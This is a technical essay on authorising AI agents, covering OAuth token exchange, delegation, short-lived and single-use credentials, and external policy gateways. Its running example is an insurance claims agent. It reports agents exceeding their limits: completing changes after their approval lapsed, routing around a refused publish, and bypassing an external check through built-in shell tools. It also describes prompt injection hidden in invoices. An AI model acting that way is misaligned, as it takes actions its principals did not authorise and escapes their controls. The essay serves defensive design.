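OAuth is a family of standards that let a program use a service on someone's behalf without that person's password. One of these standards, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, covers exchanging one token for another and distinguishes two ways of acting on someone's behalf. Suppose an agent uses a payment system for Maria. With impersonation, the payment system cannot distinguish the agent from Maria. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the payment system can identify it as acting for Maria with some of her rights.

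Suppose Maria has logged in and set the agent to work on the carpet claim. The agent's code, not the model, sends a request to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The request has four important fields:

- The subject token is Maria's, and represents the person on whose behalf the agent acts.
- The actor token is the agent's own. It could be a SPIFFE token.
- The audience is the system that will receive the new token, here the payment system.
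- The scope is the permission the agent wants, here approving payments.

The authorisation server validates both tokens. Maria's token may contain a "may_act" field naming the claims agent, which the server can use to confirm that this agent may act for her. If everything is in order, it issues a new token with contents like these:

```
{
  "iss":   "insurer-login",
  "aud":   "payment-system",
  "exp":   1793613600,
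  "scope": "payments.approve",
  "sub":   "maria",
  "act":   { "sub": "spiffe://insurer.example/claims-agent" }
}
```

The outer "sub" field names the subject, Maria, and the "act" field names the actor, the claims agent. The other fields give the issuer, audience, expiry time and scope. The payment system can now record that the claims agent approved 310 dollars for Maria.

If the agent's code leaves out the actor token, the server can only issue an impersonation token. That token has no "act" field, so the log records Maria as having approved the payment herself. Red Hat warns that impersonation also gives the agent all of Maria's permissions. This is true when she passes on her own token, but the standard also allows an impersonation token with a narrow scope, a short life or a single use. Even with these limits, the log would still attribute the agent's actions to Maria.

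Delegation can itself grant an agent too many rights. Jones and colleagues explain that an agent requesting several scopes for several services at once is asking for every scope at every service. If the claims agent requests "read" and "approve" for both the policy database and the payment system, it is asking for four rights when it needs two. It should request a separate token for each system. Scopes are also fairly crude, because they are fixed strings with no natural place for an amount or a bank account. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, for more detailed permissions.

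### Combining two sets of permissions

The token shows who is acting for whom, but RFC 8693 has no formula for how much the pair may do. Red Hat's demonstration uses a simple one:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

An agent acting for a user can do only what both the agent and the user are allowed to do. Its payment limit is therefore the lower of theirs. If Maria can approve 5,000 dollars and Tom, a trainee, can approve 200, the agent can approve at most 5,000 dollars when acting for Maria and at most 200 when acting for Tom.

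| Permission | Maria | Tom | Claims agent | Agent for Maria | Agent for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read medical files | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Approve payments, in dollars | 5,000 | 200 | 500 | 500 | 200 |

The agent can pay for the 310-dollar carpet when it works for Maria. When it works for Tom, it has to escalate the claim.

In Red Hat's version, a user named Bob belongs to finance and administration and can open three of five documents. He can open only the finance report and a public summary through an agent that covers finance and engineering. The demonstration shows that it is easy to limit access to what both the user and the agent may open. It doesn't measure how often real staff would lose access they need, which is the under-grant problem.

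Red Hat's design departs from RFC 8693 in two ways. Its tokens put the agent in the subject field and the user in the actor field, so a service that follows the standard would read them as a user acting for an agent. Red Hat also limits access to the permissions shared by everyone in a delegation chain, such as Maria, the claims agent and its invoice reader. RFC 8693 records earlier actors in nested "act" fields but forbids services to use them in access decisions, which may consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor.

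An insurer can follow the standard and still give each sub-agent less access than its parent, because the authorisation server can issue a narrower scope at every exchange. The payment system then never receives the wider permissions.

Intersecting the agent's permissions with a user's requires a user, but claims also arrive at night, when no handler is logged in. Red Hat's policy engine refuses any agent request without a user behind it. The insurer could keep a token of Maria's for the night shift, but the records would then name her for payments she knew nothing about. The records would be more accurate if the agent acted on its own authority, with the agent as the subject and no actor. Jones and colleagues count this as neither delegation nor impersonation. Only the agent's own role would then restrict its permissions, so the night-time limit should perhaps be lower than 500 dollars.

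### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, using an incident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output to the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records, which the user had no permission to write to.

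Intersecting the two sets of permissions would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because the user had no right to write to that directory. The compiler needed its own authority for one file and the user's authority for the other, and a plain file name didn't show which one applied. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that names a file and carries the permission to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, which the user didn't have.

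The claims agent approves payments for Maria, but it also writes an audit log that Maria must not be able to alter. Its code should use the delegated token for payments and the agent's own certificate for the log. The code shouldn't leave that choice to the model, because text in a claim could influence the model's output.

Delegation that limits an agent to the intersection of its own permissions and the user's prevents the user from borrowing the agent's greater power. If Tom asks the agent to approve $450, the payment system refuses because Tom's limit is $200. The token's audience field guards against a service passing on a token it received for a different purpose. For example, the payment system rejects a token meant for the policy database.

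Neither of these stops the claimant who hides instructions in an invoice. The token for the invented 480-dollar carpet would name Maria and the claims agent, who are both allowed to approve that amount, but not the claimant. Making the claimant the subject wouldn't help, because the intersection of permissions would then block every honest payment too. The insurer still needs the limits on the amount and the bank account.

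NIST seems to have reached much the same view. Booth (2026) presented NIST's agent identity principles in October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. Policy separation keeps the rules on what an agent may do separate from the agent's own decisions. A deterministic decision follows fixed rules, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer, even if a persuasive invoice prompted it.

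### One inference server, many agents

The claims agent's certificate identifies its container, but the model runs on the inference server, which has one workload identity for all the agents it serves. The operating system and the GPU driver can identify only the server process, not the agent a calculation is for. Inference servers also commonly batch requests from several callers to keep the GPU busy, so a single GPU kernel may be processing the carpet claim and an unrelated user's email at the same time.

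Each request has to carry the agent's identity so that the operator can keep one tenant's cached prompts separate from another's and find out who sent the prompt behind a suspicious reply.

The agent's certificate often can't identify the agent to the inference server on its own. A certificate authenticates the two ends of one connection, and the agent's connection may end at a gateway or load balancer in front of the server. The server then receives the gateway's certificate instead. According to SPIFFE's documentation, a token may be the only option in this situation, despite the risk of replay. In Agyn, the gateway reads the agent's identity from its certificate and passes it along the chain of calls, so every later service can identify the agent that made the request. Benkovich and Valkov describe this for the platform's services in general and don't discuss batches on a GPU, but an inference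 server could sit behind the same kind of gateway.

For the carpet claim, the request should carry the agent's name, the tenant, the claim number and a unique request number. Several programs then have something to check:

- The gateway compares the agent's name and tenant with its certificate. It discards any identity that the caller wrote into the request, and attaches a signed token of its own.
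- The inference server accepts requests only from the gateway and verifies the token. It uses the tenant's name to decide which models and cached data the request may use, and logs the request number with the model version.
- The agent's code checks that the reply carries the same request number, so that it doesn't act on an answer meant for another agent.
- The payment system ignores all of this and checks the delegated token, with Maria as subject and the claims agent as actor.

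The delegated token should never go to the inference server, which makes no payments. Sending it there would give an attacker another place to steal it, along with many other agents' tokens. A request to the model needs to identify the caller, but it doesn't need authority to spend money. The payment system also shouldn't treat the inference server's identity as authorization for a payment, since every agent on the platform shares that identity.

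This arrangement concentrates trust in the gateway. Whoever controls it can put any agent's name on any request, and the GPU has no independent record to check the name against. SPIFFE's Broker API raises a similar concern because it lets a broker fetch identities for the workloads it represents, and a compromised broker could presumably misuse all of them. An operator could limit the damage by giving each tenant a separate gateway, even where tenants share the model.

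### What the standards settle

The basic pieces already have stable specifications. RFC 8693 is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), so it has passed public review and has the community's consensus. SPIFFE marks its certificate format as stable. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

The rules written specifically for agents are less mature. NIST's *Back to the Future* lists Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant as emerging standards. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, which would carry the context of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents and help ensure that access shrinks along the way.

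Red Hat's reversed fields illustrate a gap that McGuinness (2026) tries to close in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. McGuinness argues that existing specifications provide the "act" field but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to state what type of actor each one is. The proposal is an individual draft from April 2026 that expires on 1 November, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

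NIST's own project is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and existing standards. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a project for agents. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments", and a draft project description is yet to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now have to call AI.) The ten tenets are guidance in a blog post, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them.

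The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tool servers, made authorisation optional. A tool server that used authorisation had to accept only tokens meant for that server, and could not forward them to other services. This prevents the misuse of tokens between services, but does not protect against the claimant's hidden instructions. The protocol also lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST notes that the protocol warns against using this feature to request sensitive information. If Maria typed her password into such a request, the agent could impersonate her again.

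An insurer that runs its own login system, agents and payment system doesn't have to wait for the drafts, because it can decide what goes in each field. The lack of agreement matters more when the claims agent deals with another company, such as a repair firm that must tell from the token whether a person or a program ordered the new carpet.

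## Access that expires

The delegated token for the carpet claim names the claims agent, the payment system and Maria, and it has an expiry time. The claim takes a few minutes, so the agent doesn't need permission to pay it tomorrow.

Standing privilege is access that remains whether or not a task needs it. The claims agent has standing privilege if it can approve payments when no claim is open. Under just-in-time access, the agent receives that permission when a claim requires it and loses it afterwards. A short-lived credential expires automatically after minutes or hours. Revocation ends access before the expiry time, usually because someone suspects a theft.

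An agent can hold short-lived credentials and still have standing privilege. If a program issues it a new 15-minute payment token every ten minutes, all night, the agent can always pay. An agent can also have temporary privilege while keeping the same credential for a year, if an administrator adds it to a list of approved payers for one claim and then removes it.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of machine identities, sets a target of zero standing privilege, under which agents "never possess a credential at rest". Common practice is far from this. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to store API keys, which work like passwords for programs, in unencrypted environment variables.

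The target is also impossible if taken literally, because an agent needs some credential to request its first one. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They propose separating the credential that proves which program is asking from the authority to do anything. The claims agent's SPIFFE certificate can serve as proof of identity, provided that the payment system never accepts it as permission to pay.

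### One grant from request to expiry

For the carpet, a just-in-time grant could run like this:

1. Request: after the policy lookup, the agent's code asks the authorisation server for permission to pay 310 dollars on claim 4417. It presents the agent's certificate and Maria's token.
2. Decision: the server checks that the claim is open and unpaid, that the policy covers carpets, and that Maria and the agent may both approve this amount.
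3. Issue: the server signs a token for the payment system alone, limited to this claim and amount, with a lifetime of five minutes.
4. Use: the payment system checks the signature, audience, expiry time and limits before it pays.
5. Renewal: if the payment system is down for ten minutes, the agent's code requests a new token and the server makes the decision again. By then a handler may have closed the claim.
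6. Expiry: the payment system refuses the token from then on, and nobody has to remember to withdraw anything.

Just-in-time access often becomes standing privilege again because many platforms renew credentials automatically without checking whether the task still exists.

### Lifetimes in Kubernetes and AWS

Kubernetes renews access tokens automatically. Its kubelet, a helper program on each machine, fetches a token for the pod's service account, writes it to a file inside the pod and replaces it before it expires. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* gives a default lifetime of one hour. According to the documentation of kubernetes_asyncio, a Python library for Kubernetes, the lifetime must be at least ten minutes, and the kubelet tries to replace a token once it has used up 80% of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old. The kubelet renews the token without checking whether the agent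 has a claim to work on.

Each of these tokens belongs to one pod and is intended for one recipient, called its audience. By default the audience is the API server, the cluster's control interface, and any other recipient should reject the token. The insurer would therefore configure a separate token for each outside system that accepts Kubernetes identities.

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program assumes a role and receives temporary credentials for a session. The session lasts one hour by default and can last up to 12 hours if the role's settings permit it. A program that uses one role to assume another gets one hour at most. The program can also attach a session policy when it assumes the role, which limits the session to what both the role and the policy allow. For example, a program can assume a general "claims" role with a policy that only lets the session read one folder.

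| | Kubernetes service account token | AWS role session |
|---|---|---|
| Default lifetime | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Shortest lifetime | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest lifetime | Depends on the cluster's settings | 12 hours, or 1 hour through a second role |
| How to end it early | Delete the pod | Add a policy that denies older sessions |

Ending access early is awkward in Kubernetes, which has no specific way to invalidate a service account token bound to a pod. An administrator who distrusts the token has to delete the pod. The API server then rejects the token, but an outside service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires. To detect that the pod is gone, the service has to send the token to Kubernetes for review.

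AWS can't revoke temporary credentials either, but it evaluates their permissions at every request, as AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. An administrator can therefore attach a policy to the role that denies everything to sessions that began before a certain time. This locks out every program using the role, including legitimate ones, until each starts a new session. AWS also documents conditions that block a single session without affecting the others.

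Operators should check the expiry time inside the token, not just how often the file changes. An operator described a cluster that replaced the token every hour although each token was valid for a year, in a 2021 question on AWS's user forum titled *kubernetes projected service account token expiry time issue*. Kubernetes still lets administrators create tokens that never expire, though it advises against this.

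### What a stolen token is worth

If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime, the token stays usable for half that lifetime on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token.

Early replacement slightly increases the average time a thief can use a stolen token. If the kubelet replaces a one-hour token after 48 minutes, the token in the pod is between 0 and 48 minutes old, so a thief can use it for 12 to 60 minutes, or 36 on average. In the cluster from the forum post, a thief would have had almost the whole year every time.

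At two calls a second, a thief can make 900 calls in 7.5 minutes. If each call approves 500 dollars, the total is 450,000 dollars, even though every call stays within the 500-dollar limit.

Expiring access therefore also needs limits on rate and total amount. If the payment system accepts one approval a minute from the claims agent, the thief gets about eight payments, or 4,000 dollars. A limit of 2,000 dollars an hour would halve that. The payment system has to count by agent and by claim, because a count attached to the token would reset with each renewal.

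### When the intruder can renew

These calculations apply only if the thief copied the token and no longer has access to the agent's container. An intruder who controls the container can wait for the kubelet to deliver the next token, so the token's lifetime hardly matters.

AWS's revocation has the same gap. *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the policy covers existing sessions and any that begin within about 30 seconds. It does not affect later sessions, so an intruder who can still assume the role will be back in under a minute. The insurer should first cut off renewal by stopping the pod and removing its right to assume the role, and then deny the sessions already issued. A short credential lifetime does help at this stage, since any copies the intruder took soon stop working.

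Binding a token to a private key protects against the use of copied tokens. The issuer writes a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The payment system checks both the fingerprint and the signature, so a thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the private key.

How much protection this adds depends on where the key is stored. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes adapting passkeys, the key pairs that replace passwords on phones and laptops, for agents. Its design keeps the private key in hardware so that nobody can copy it.

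| What the intruder does | Bearer token | Token bound to a key in a file | Token bound to a key in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the token in a log | Can use it until it expires | Cannot use it | Cannot use it |
| Copies all the container's files and leaves | Can use it until it expires | Can use it at least until it expires | Cannot use it |
| Controls the running agent | Can use and renew it | Can use and renew it | Can use and renew it, but only while in control |
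| Hides instructions in an invoice | The agent may misuse it | The agent may misuse it | The agent may misuse it |

Hardware keys can't prevent the fraud in the last row, because the real agent signs the request with the real key. *Agent Authenticator* adds human approval of individual actions for such cases, which would protect the insurer but require Maria to confirm every carpet.

### A credential for one approved action

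Limiting a token to a single action also reduces its value. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that does this for changes to cloud infrastructure. In the paper's example, an agent proposes to open port 443 of a firewall to a specific range of addresses. A separate approval system checks the proposal and signs a certificate that states the exact operation, target and parameters, a validity period, and a nonce (a value the system accepts only once).

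The agent passes this certificate to the broker, and the broker checks that:

- the signature is genuine and the request matches the certificate exactly,
- the certificate has not expired, and neither the security policy nor a global revocation counter has changed since the approval,
- the firewall is still in the state that the approval system saw,
- nobody has used the nonce before.

The broker then reserves the nonce in a database, obtains a short-lived credential, makes the change itself and signs a record of the result. The agent never holds the credential. In the carpet example, the certificate would cover a payment of 310 dollars to the account on the policy, and the check on the current state would test whether claim 4417 is still open and unpaid.

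He and Yu measured the delay in 5,000 trials per configuration on live AWS and Kubernetes systems. The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 to an AWS one, where the state check alone took 85.3. An insurer wouldn't notice either delay. They also tested the broker on nine kinds of fault, such as reused nonces, altered parameters and outdated policies, with 1,000 cases of each, and it blocked all of them. After a revocation, it rejected every request within 5.2 seconds. In 50 simulated crashes, it never made the same change twice.

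The developers tested their own prototype against the faults it was built to catch, so a perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The broker also has no way to check whether an approved action is a good idea, so it will pay a forged plumber's invoice if the approval system accepts it.

"Single-use" fits the certificate better than the credential behind it, which on AWS remains valid for at least 15 minutes. He and Yu rely on session policies and a filtering proxy to limit what a thief could do with that credential. They report 60-second tokens on Kubernetes, which appears to conflict with the documented minimum of ten minutes. The design also works only if the target refuses everyone but the broker, because otherwise someone could bypass it with, for example, an old payment key in a developer's script.

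### When access lapses during a payment

Suppose the agent approves 310 dollars, the payment goes through, and the network loses the reply. The token has expired, and the agent has no confirmation that the customer received the money. If it gets a new token and tries again, the customer may be paid twice. Single-use tokens don't prevent this, because each attempt uses a different token.

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) deliberately left agents unsure of an action's outcome. The agents made this mistake, repeating the same action, in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout and 24% after a handover or restart. Everyday rates should be much lower, since most payments return a clear reply. But when the issuer tracked only used tokens, it granted a new one for every repeated request.

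Their remedy is a lasting record of the approval itself, and every later token for the same payment must refer to it. The record moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the payment and to "committed" after it. The payment system also receives an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry. If it has already handled a payment with that label, it returns the earlier result without moving money again. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process at different points, no payment or other action happened twice, but a payment could still happen twice if the payment system ignored the label.

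The record has to match requests for the same payment even when they are written differently. In a separate test, 13.9% of equivalent requests initially went undetected, and rules written for each tool cut this to 0.9%. The insurer can avoid most of the problem by having its own code build the label from the claim number.

He and Yu's broker seems to leave a gap when it can't determine whether a change happened. In that case, it treats the certificate as used and tells the agent to get a new one. The new certificate has a new nonce, so only the check on the current state could reveal that the first payment went through.

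If access lapses before the payment system records a payment, the system should refuse the payment and change nothing. If the system has already recorded it, the payment stands, because the access was valid when the payment took effect. An agent that doesn't know which case applies should get a new token, ask the system about the original payment, and retry only with the same label.

This rule holds only if the payment system checks the approval and records the payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise a handler could withdraw the approval after the check but before the payment is recorded. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem and a harder version in which approvals and payments are in different systems. In the harder version, the approval system issues a reservation, which is a single-use permission for the exact payment. The payment system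 uses up the reservation in the same step as it records the payment.

A reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn. If Maria withdraws her approval one second after the system issues a ten-second reservation, the payment can still go through for the next nine seconds. But a very short reservation can expire before the operation finishes. With sixteen workers in one program, almost none of the operations finished within 100 milliseconds, while about 99% finished within one second. When each worker ran as its own process, more than 95% finished within 100 milliseconds. The insurer should measure its own delays before it chooses a reservation length.

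Agents can't be relied on to notice when their authorisation lapses. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents knew that they could make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, but the approval or one of the conditions changed partway through. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, although in some runs no tool could have shown them that the authorisation had lapsed. With a notice, the figures fell to 1 and 0. A notice is well worth sending, but it can arrive too late, so the payment system still has to check that the authorisation holds.

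An agent's instructions should also cover what to do after a refusal. In a coding test, three leading models tried to publish software after losing approval for the live system. The service refused, and in 11 of 12 runs they followed their instructions and published to a separately approved test system. The claims agent's instructions should include passing the claim to a handler when it is refused access.

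### Jobs that outlast their tokens

The insurer also trains a fraud-detection model on past claims, which takes three days on shared GPUs. AWS raised its maximum session length to 12 hours in 2018 so that longer jobs could finish without code for renewing credentials, according to AWS's *Longer Sessions For IAM Roles* (2018). Even with 12-hour sessions, the training job would need new credentials five times before it finished. With one-hour Kubernetes tokens replaced every 48 minutes, it would use about 90 tokens.

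| Approach | Access the training job holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Everything it needs, for all 72 hours | An intruder at any hour can read all the claims |
| Separate credentials per stage | Only what the current stage needs | A copy of the data stays on the training machine |
| Broker that reads the data | No storage credential | The broker needs lasting access and can slow the GPUs |

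Renewal needs the fewest changes. Programs have to reread the token file, because one that reads it only at the start will fail when the token expires. For older programs that can't reread it, Kubernetes suggests a sidecar, a helper container in the same pod that fetches new tokens. But a job whose token renews automatically for three days has standing privilege for that whole time. At a minimum, the issuer should check at each renewal that the job is still running and still approved.

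Dividing the job into stages shortens the exposure. If copying the claims takes two hours, training takes 68, and testing and publishing the model takes two, the job needs to read the claims store for only two hours instead of 72. During training it needs permission only to save its progress, and permission to publish can wait until the model has passed its tests. But expiry doesn't delete the copied claims, so an intruder who arrives on the second day can still read them from the disk.

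A broker suits data that is too sensitive or too large to copy. It holds the storage credential, reads the claims and passes them to the job in batches. It can limit how much data the job receives and stop sending it when the job ends. An intruder could still collect each batch as it arrives, and expensive GPUs would sit idle whenever the broker fell behind.

For the fraud model, stages seem the best starting point, because the insurer can remove names and account numbers while it copies the data. Whichever approach the insurer takes, the job should save its progress every hour or so to storage it can reach without the expiring credential. If a renewal is refused, the job then loses about an hour of training instead of two days.

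### GPU reservations

A GPU reservation is time-bound access to the machine, so, as with a token, someone has to decide who gets it, for how long, and whether to extend it. If the platform extends a reservation whenever the job is still running, the job has standing privilege over the hardware, and an intruder can keep the GPU by keeping the job running. The scheduler should decide each extension separately, based on the job's approval and what other tenants need.

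When the time runs out, the platform should warn the job to save its work, stop its processes, take away the GPU and clear the GPU's memory before the next tenant arrives. It should also end the job's access to outside systems, which doesn't happen automatically. Deleting the pod invalidates its Kubernetes tokens, at least for services that check with Kubernetes, but a 12-hour AWS session started in the last hour of the reservation would remain valid for at least 11 hours after the reservation ends. The platform should request sessions that end with the reservation, and deny requests from any session still valid when a job finishes early.

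## Enforcing limits outside the agent's own process

Some program has to refuse a job's requests after its reservation ends and enforce the 500-dollar limit, the list of tools and a token's expiry time. If that program is the agent, the limits are only as reliable as the agent is.

### The argument for an outside check

An agent may do something its owner doesn't want because someone has misled it or because it has made a mistake. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tried eight attacks modelled on recorded agent incidents against 15 models. Each model faced each attack five times, and a single dangerous tool call counted as a failure. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused three. The length of the surrounding text can also affect whether a model refuses. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused an instruction to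 leak data when it appeared in about 500 tokens of text, but tried to obey it in every longer text, from 4,000 to 48,000 tokens.

Agents also go wrong without an attacker. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that NVIDIA lists blocked actions, bugs, missing tools and undefined instructions among the causes.

A limit does not bind an agent that can alter or ignore it. A model can ignore an instruction in its prompt, and an agent can edit a settings file in a folder it can write to. Kodathala connected an external check to two agent runtimes (programs that run the model in a loop and carry out its tool calls) but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never consulted the check.

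The check must therefore sit where the agent cannot change it. As NVIDIA (2026) puts it, "An agent cannot govern itself." But in Kodathala's experiment, an external check that the agent couldn't change made no difference, because the agent had another route. Every route to a sensitive action must also pass through the check, a requirement Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation.

The argument leaves open how far outside the check must be. A model only produces text, so it can't rewrite the code around it unless a tool lets it run commands or write files. The claims agent has no such tool, so a hidden instruction in an invoice couldn't disable a check in the agent's own code. An invoice that exploited a bug in the code that opens documents could, because the attacker would then control the whole process. A coding agent with a shell is always exposed to this kind of takeover, even without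 such a bug.

Kodathala argues for putting the check on a different machine, but did not compare this design with defences that run inside the agent's process. The advantage of a separate machine has therefore not yet been measured.

### The request and its purpose

An outside check receives a request such as "pay 480 dollars to this account" without the reasoning that led to it. HackerNoon's *Authorization Belongs Inside the OpenClaw Agent Loop (Not at the Edge)* argues that authorisation must depend on an agent's purpose as well as its identity, because one agent may attempt different actions for different reasons. The article's demonstration checks every step of the agent's loop and gives a reason for each refusal so the agent can replan, but a separate policy service still makes the decision. The demonstration therefore changes how often checks happen and what the agent learns from them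 more than who performs them.

The harder problem is finding a trustworthy statement of the request's purpose. The agent can't reliably provide one, because an agent that believes a forged invoice will sincerely report that it is paying a plumber. The purpose has to come from a record that the agent didn't write, such as the claims system's entry for claim 4417. An outside check can compare the request with this record, but it can't catch false information that appears in both.

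Kodathala's test on simulated banking tasks shows that such a comparison can block legitimate work. The check allowed payments only to known payees. Under attack, two models made seven tool calls that would have served the attacker, and the check blocked all of them. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that each model completed fell from 100% to 80%. Neither model had completed an attack without the check, so the check prevented no successful fraud in this test.

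The insurer's rule of paying only into the account on the policy would have a similar drawback. A customer who has just changed banks would have to wait for a handler, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

### Four places for the check

| Place | What it can check | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system around the sandbox | Files, new processes, network connections | A flaw in the kernel, or an allowed service that can reach further than the agent |
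| A credential proxy | Requests that need a credential | A copy of the credential elsewhere, or a harmful request that fits the rules |
| A gateway on another host | The tool, its arguments and the user | A tool that bypasses the gateway, or an attack within the user's own authority |
| A separate network processor | Traffic between the agent, its model and outside services | Poor rules, or harmful traffic that looks ordinary |

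The operating system can stop the claims agent from opening another tenant's files or connecting to an unknown address, but it can't distinguish an encrypted message to the payment system that approves 310 dollars from one that approves 480. Containers also share the kernel that enforces these rules. Two common products add a layer between the containers and the shared kernel, so attackers have to break both. gVisor handles a container's kernel requests in a separate program, and Kata Containers gives each pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

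A credential proxy is a separate service that adds the credential to an agent's request, so the agent never holds it. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) describes an open-source project by the security engineer Niels Provos that does this for personal assistants. A trusted process receives every tool call and allows it, denies it or passes it to a person. The agent can't read the user's credentials or change its own rules. Users write their rules in plain English, a language model translates them into fixed rules, and further automated steps look for gaps. A translation error that those steps miss would become a rule, so someone should read the translated rules. Provos calls the project early research.

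Like He and Yu's broker, a proxy prevents the theft of a credential but not its misuse.

Kodathala's aiAuthZ is a gateway on another host. It first establishes who is asking:

1. Maria sends the message "process claim 4417". Her software attaches a code that only someone with her secret key could compute, covering her name, the session, the message, a nonce and the time.
2. The gateway checks the code. It rejects messages more than five minutes old and any nonce that it has seen before.
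3. Each time the agent calls a tool, its runtime must name Maria's most recent verified message.
4. The gateway checks whether Maria's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable and whether the agent has exceeded a rate limit. It then allows or refuses the call and records the decision.

With the gateway in place, none of the eight attacks succeeded against any of the 15 models. The set-up almost guaranteed this result, because the attacks needed tools that the policy reserved for owners and the test treated the caller as a non-owner. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the useful result is that the outcome no longer depends on which model the agent uses. The decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, which seems to exclude the network trip to the other host.

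The identity check mattered more in a comparison across nine types of incident. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the owner to use a tool that the owner needs. Without an identity check, a gateway can't block that tool for an impostor without also blocking it for the owner.

Neither the delegated token nor this identity check can stop a claimant's hidden instruction, because the agent follows it while working for Maria. Kodathala states that only the limits on arguments and rates remain in that case.

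Kodathala proposes three ways to stop an agent from bypassing the gateway. The weakest is a program that scans the runtime's settings for built-in tools that do the same job. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps all credentials on the gateway, so an agent that finds another route can't log in. For the gateway to work, an operator therefore also needs network rules and a credential proxy.

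A network processor, which NVIDIA calls a data processing unit, is a network card with its own processors and software. It can monitor the host as well as network traffic. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) describes security software on an older card, BlueField-3, that reads parts of the host's memory. The software reports new processes, suspicious connections and hashes of running programs without help from the host. This would reveal an intruder's program in the claims agent's container, but not a wrong payment by the real agent, which would involve no new program or unusual connection.

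### OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell combines a sandbox with a credential proxy. It is open-source software with four parts:

- The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts its files and processes.
- The supervisor runs outside the sandbox, checks each outgoing request against the policy and controls the use of credentials.
- The gateway creates sandboxes and manages their policies. Unlike aiAuthZ's gateway, it is a management service.
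- The policy prover checks that a policy stays within a ceiling set by the organisation.

Each sandbox has one policy file. NVIDIA's *open source agent runtime security policies compliance review* says that this file lists all of the sandbox's permissions, with no hidden defaults, and that reviewers can compare its versions as they would those of a program. The claims agent's file would let the agent read its own program and the current claim file, and connect to the inference server, the policy database and the payment system. OpenShell refuses any connection the file doesn't list.

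According to NVIDIA's documentation, an operator can change the network rules at any time while the agent is working, but the file and process rules are fixed when the sandbox starts. The insurer could therefore cut the agent's connection to the policy database after the lookup, as per-task permissions require, but it would have to start a new sandbox to remove the agent's access to a folder.

The agent receives a placeholder instead of a credential. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell replaces the placeholder with the real credential when the agent sends a request, but only if the request goes to an endpoint authorised for that credential. If a hidden instruction made the agent print everything it knew about a payment login, a fraudster would get only the placeholder.

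The supervisor can also allow some kinds of request to a service and block others. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may read from an approved service but not write to it. But the claims agent needs to write to the payment system, and a rule that only permits or blocks writing would treat payments of 310 dollars and 3,100 dollars the same way.

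An agent that meets a restriction can propose a change to its policy, but NVIDIA leaves final approval to the user. The prover adds a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes translating an OpenShell policy into formal logic and testing whether one policy is contained in another. A program called a solver searches for a request that the new policy would allow but the ceiling would forbid. If it proves that no such request exists, the new policy is within the ceiling. The proof covers the policy as written, so it can't show that the ceiling is sensible or that the supervisor has no bugs.

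OpenShell is also young. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* records that version 0.1.6, dated 27 October 2026, was the first in which gateways would not start without authentication. In earlier versions, an operator could apparently leave the gateway, which manages every sandbox's policy, open to anyone who could reach it.

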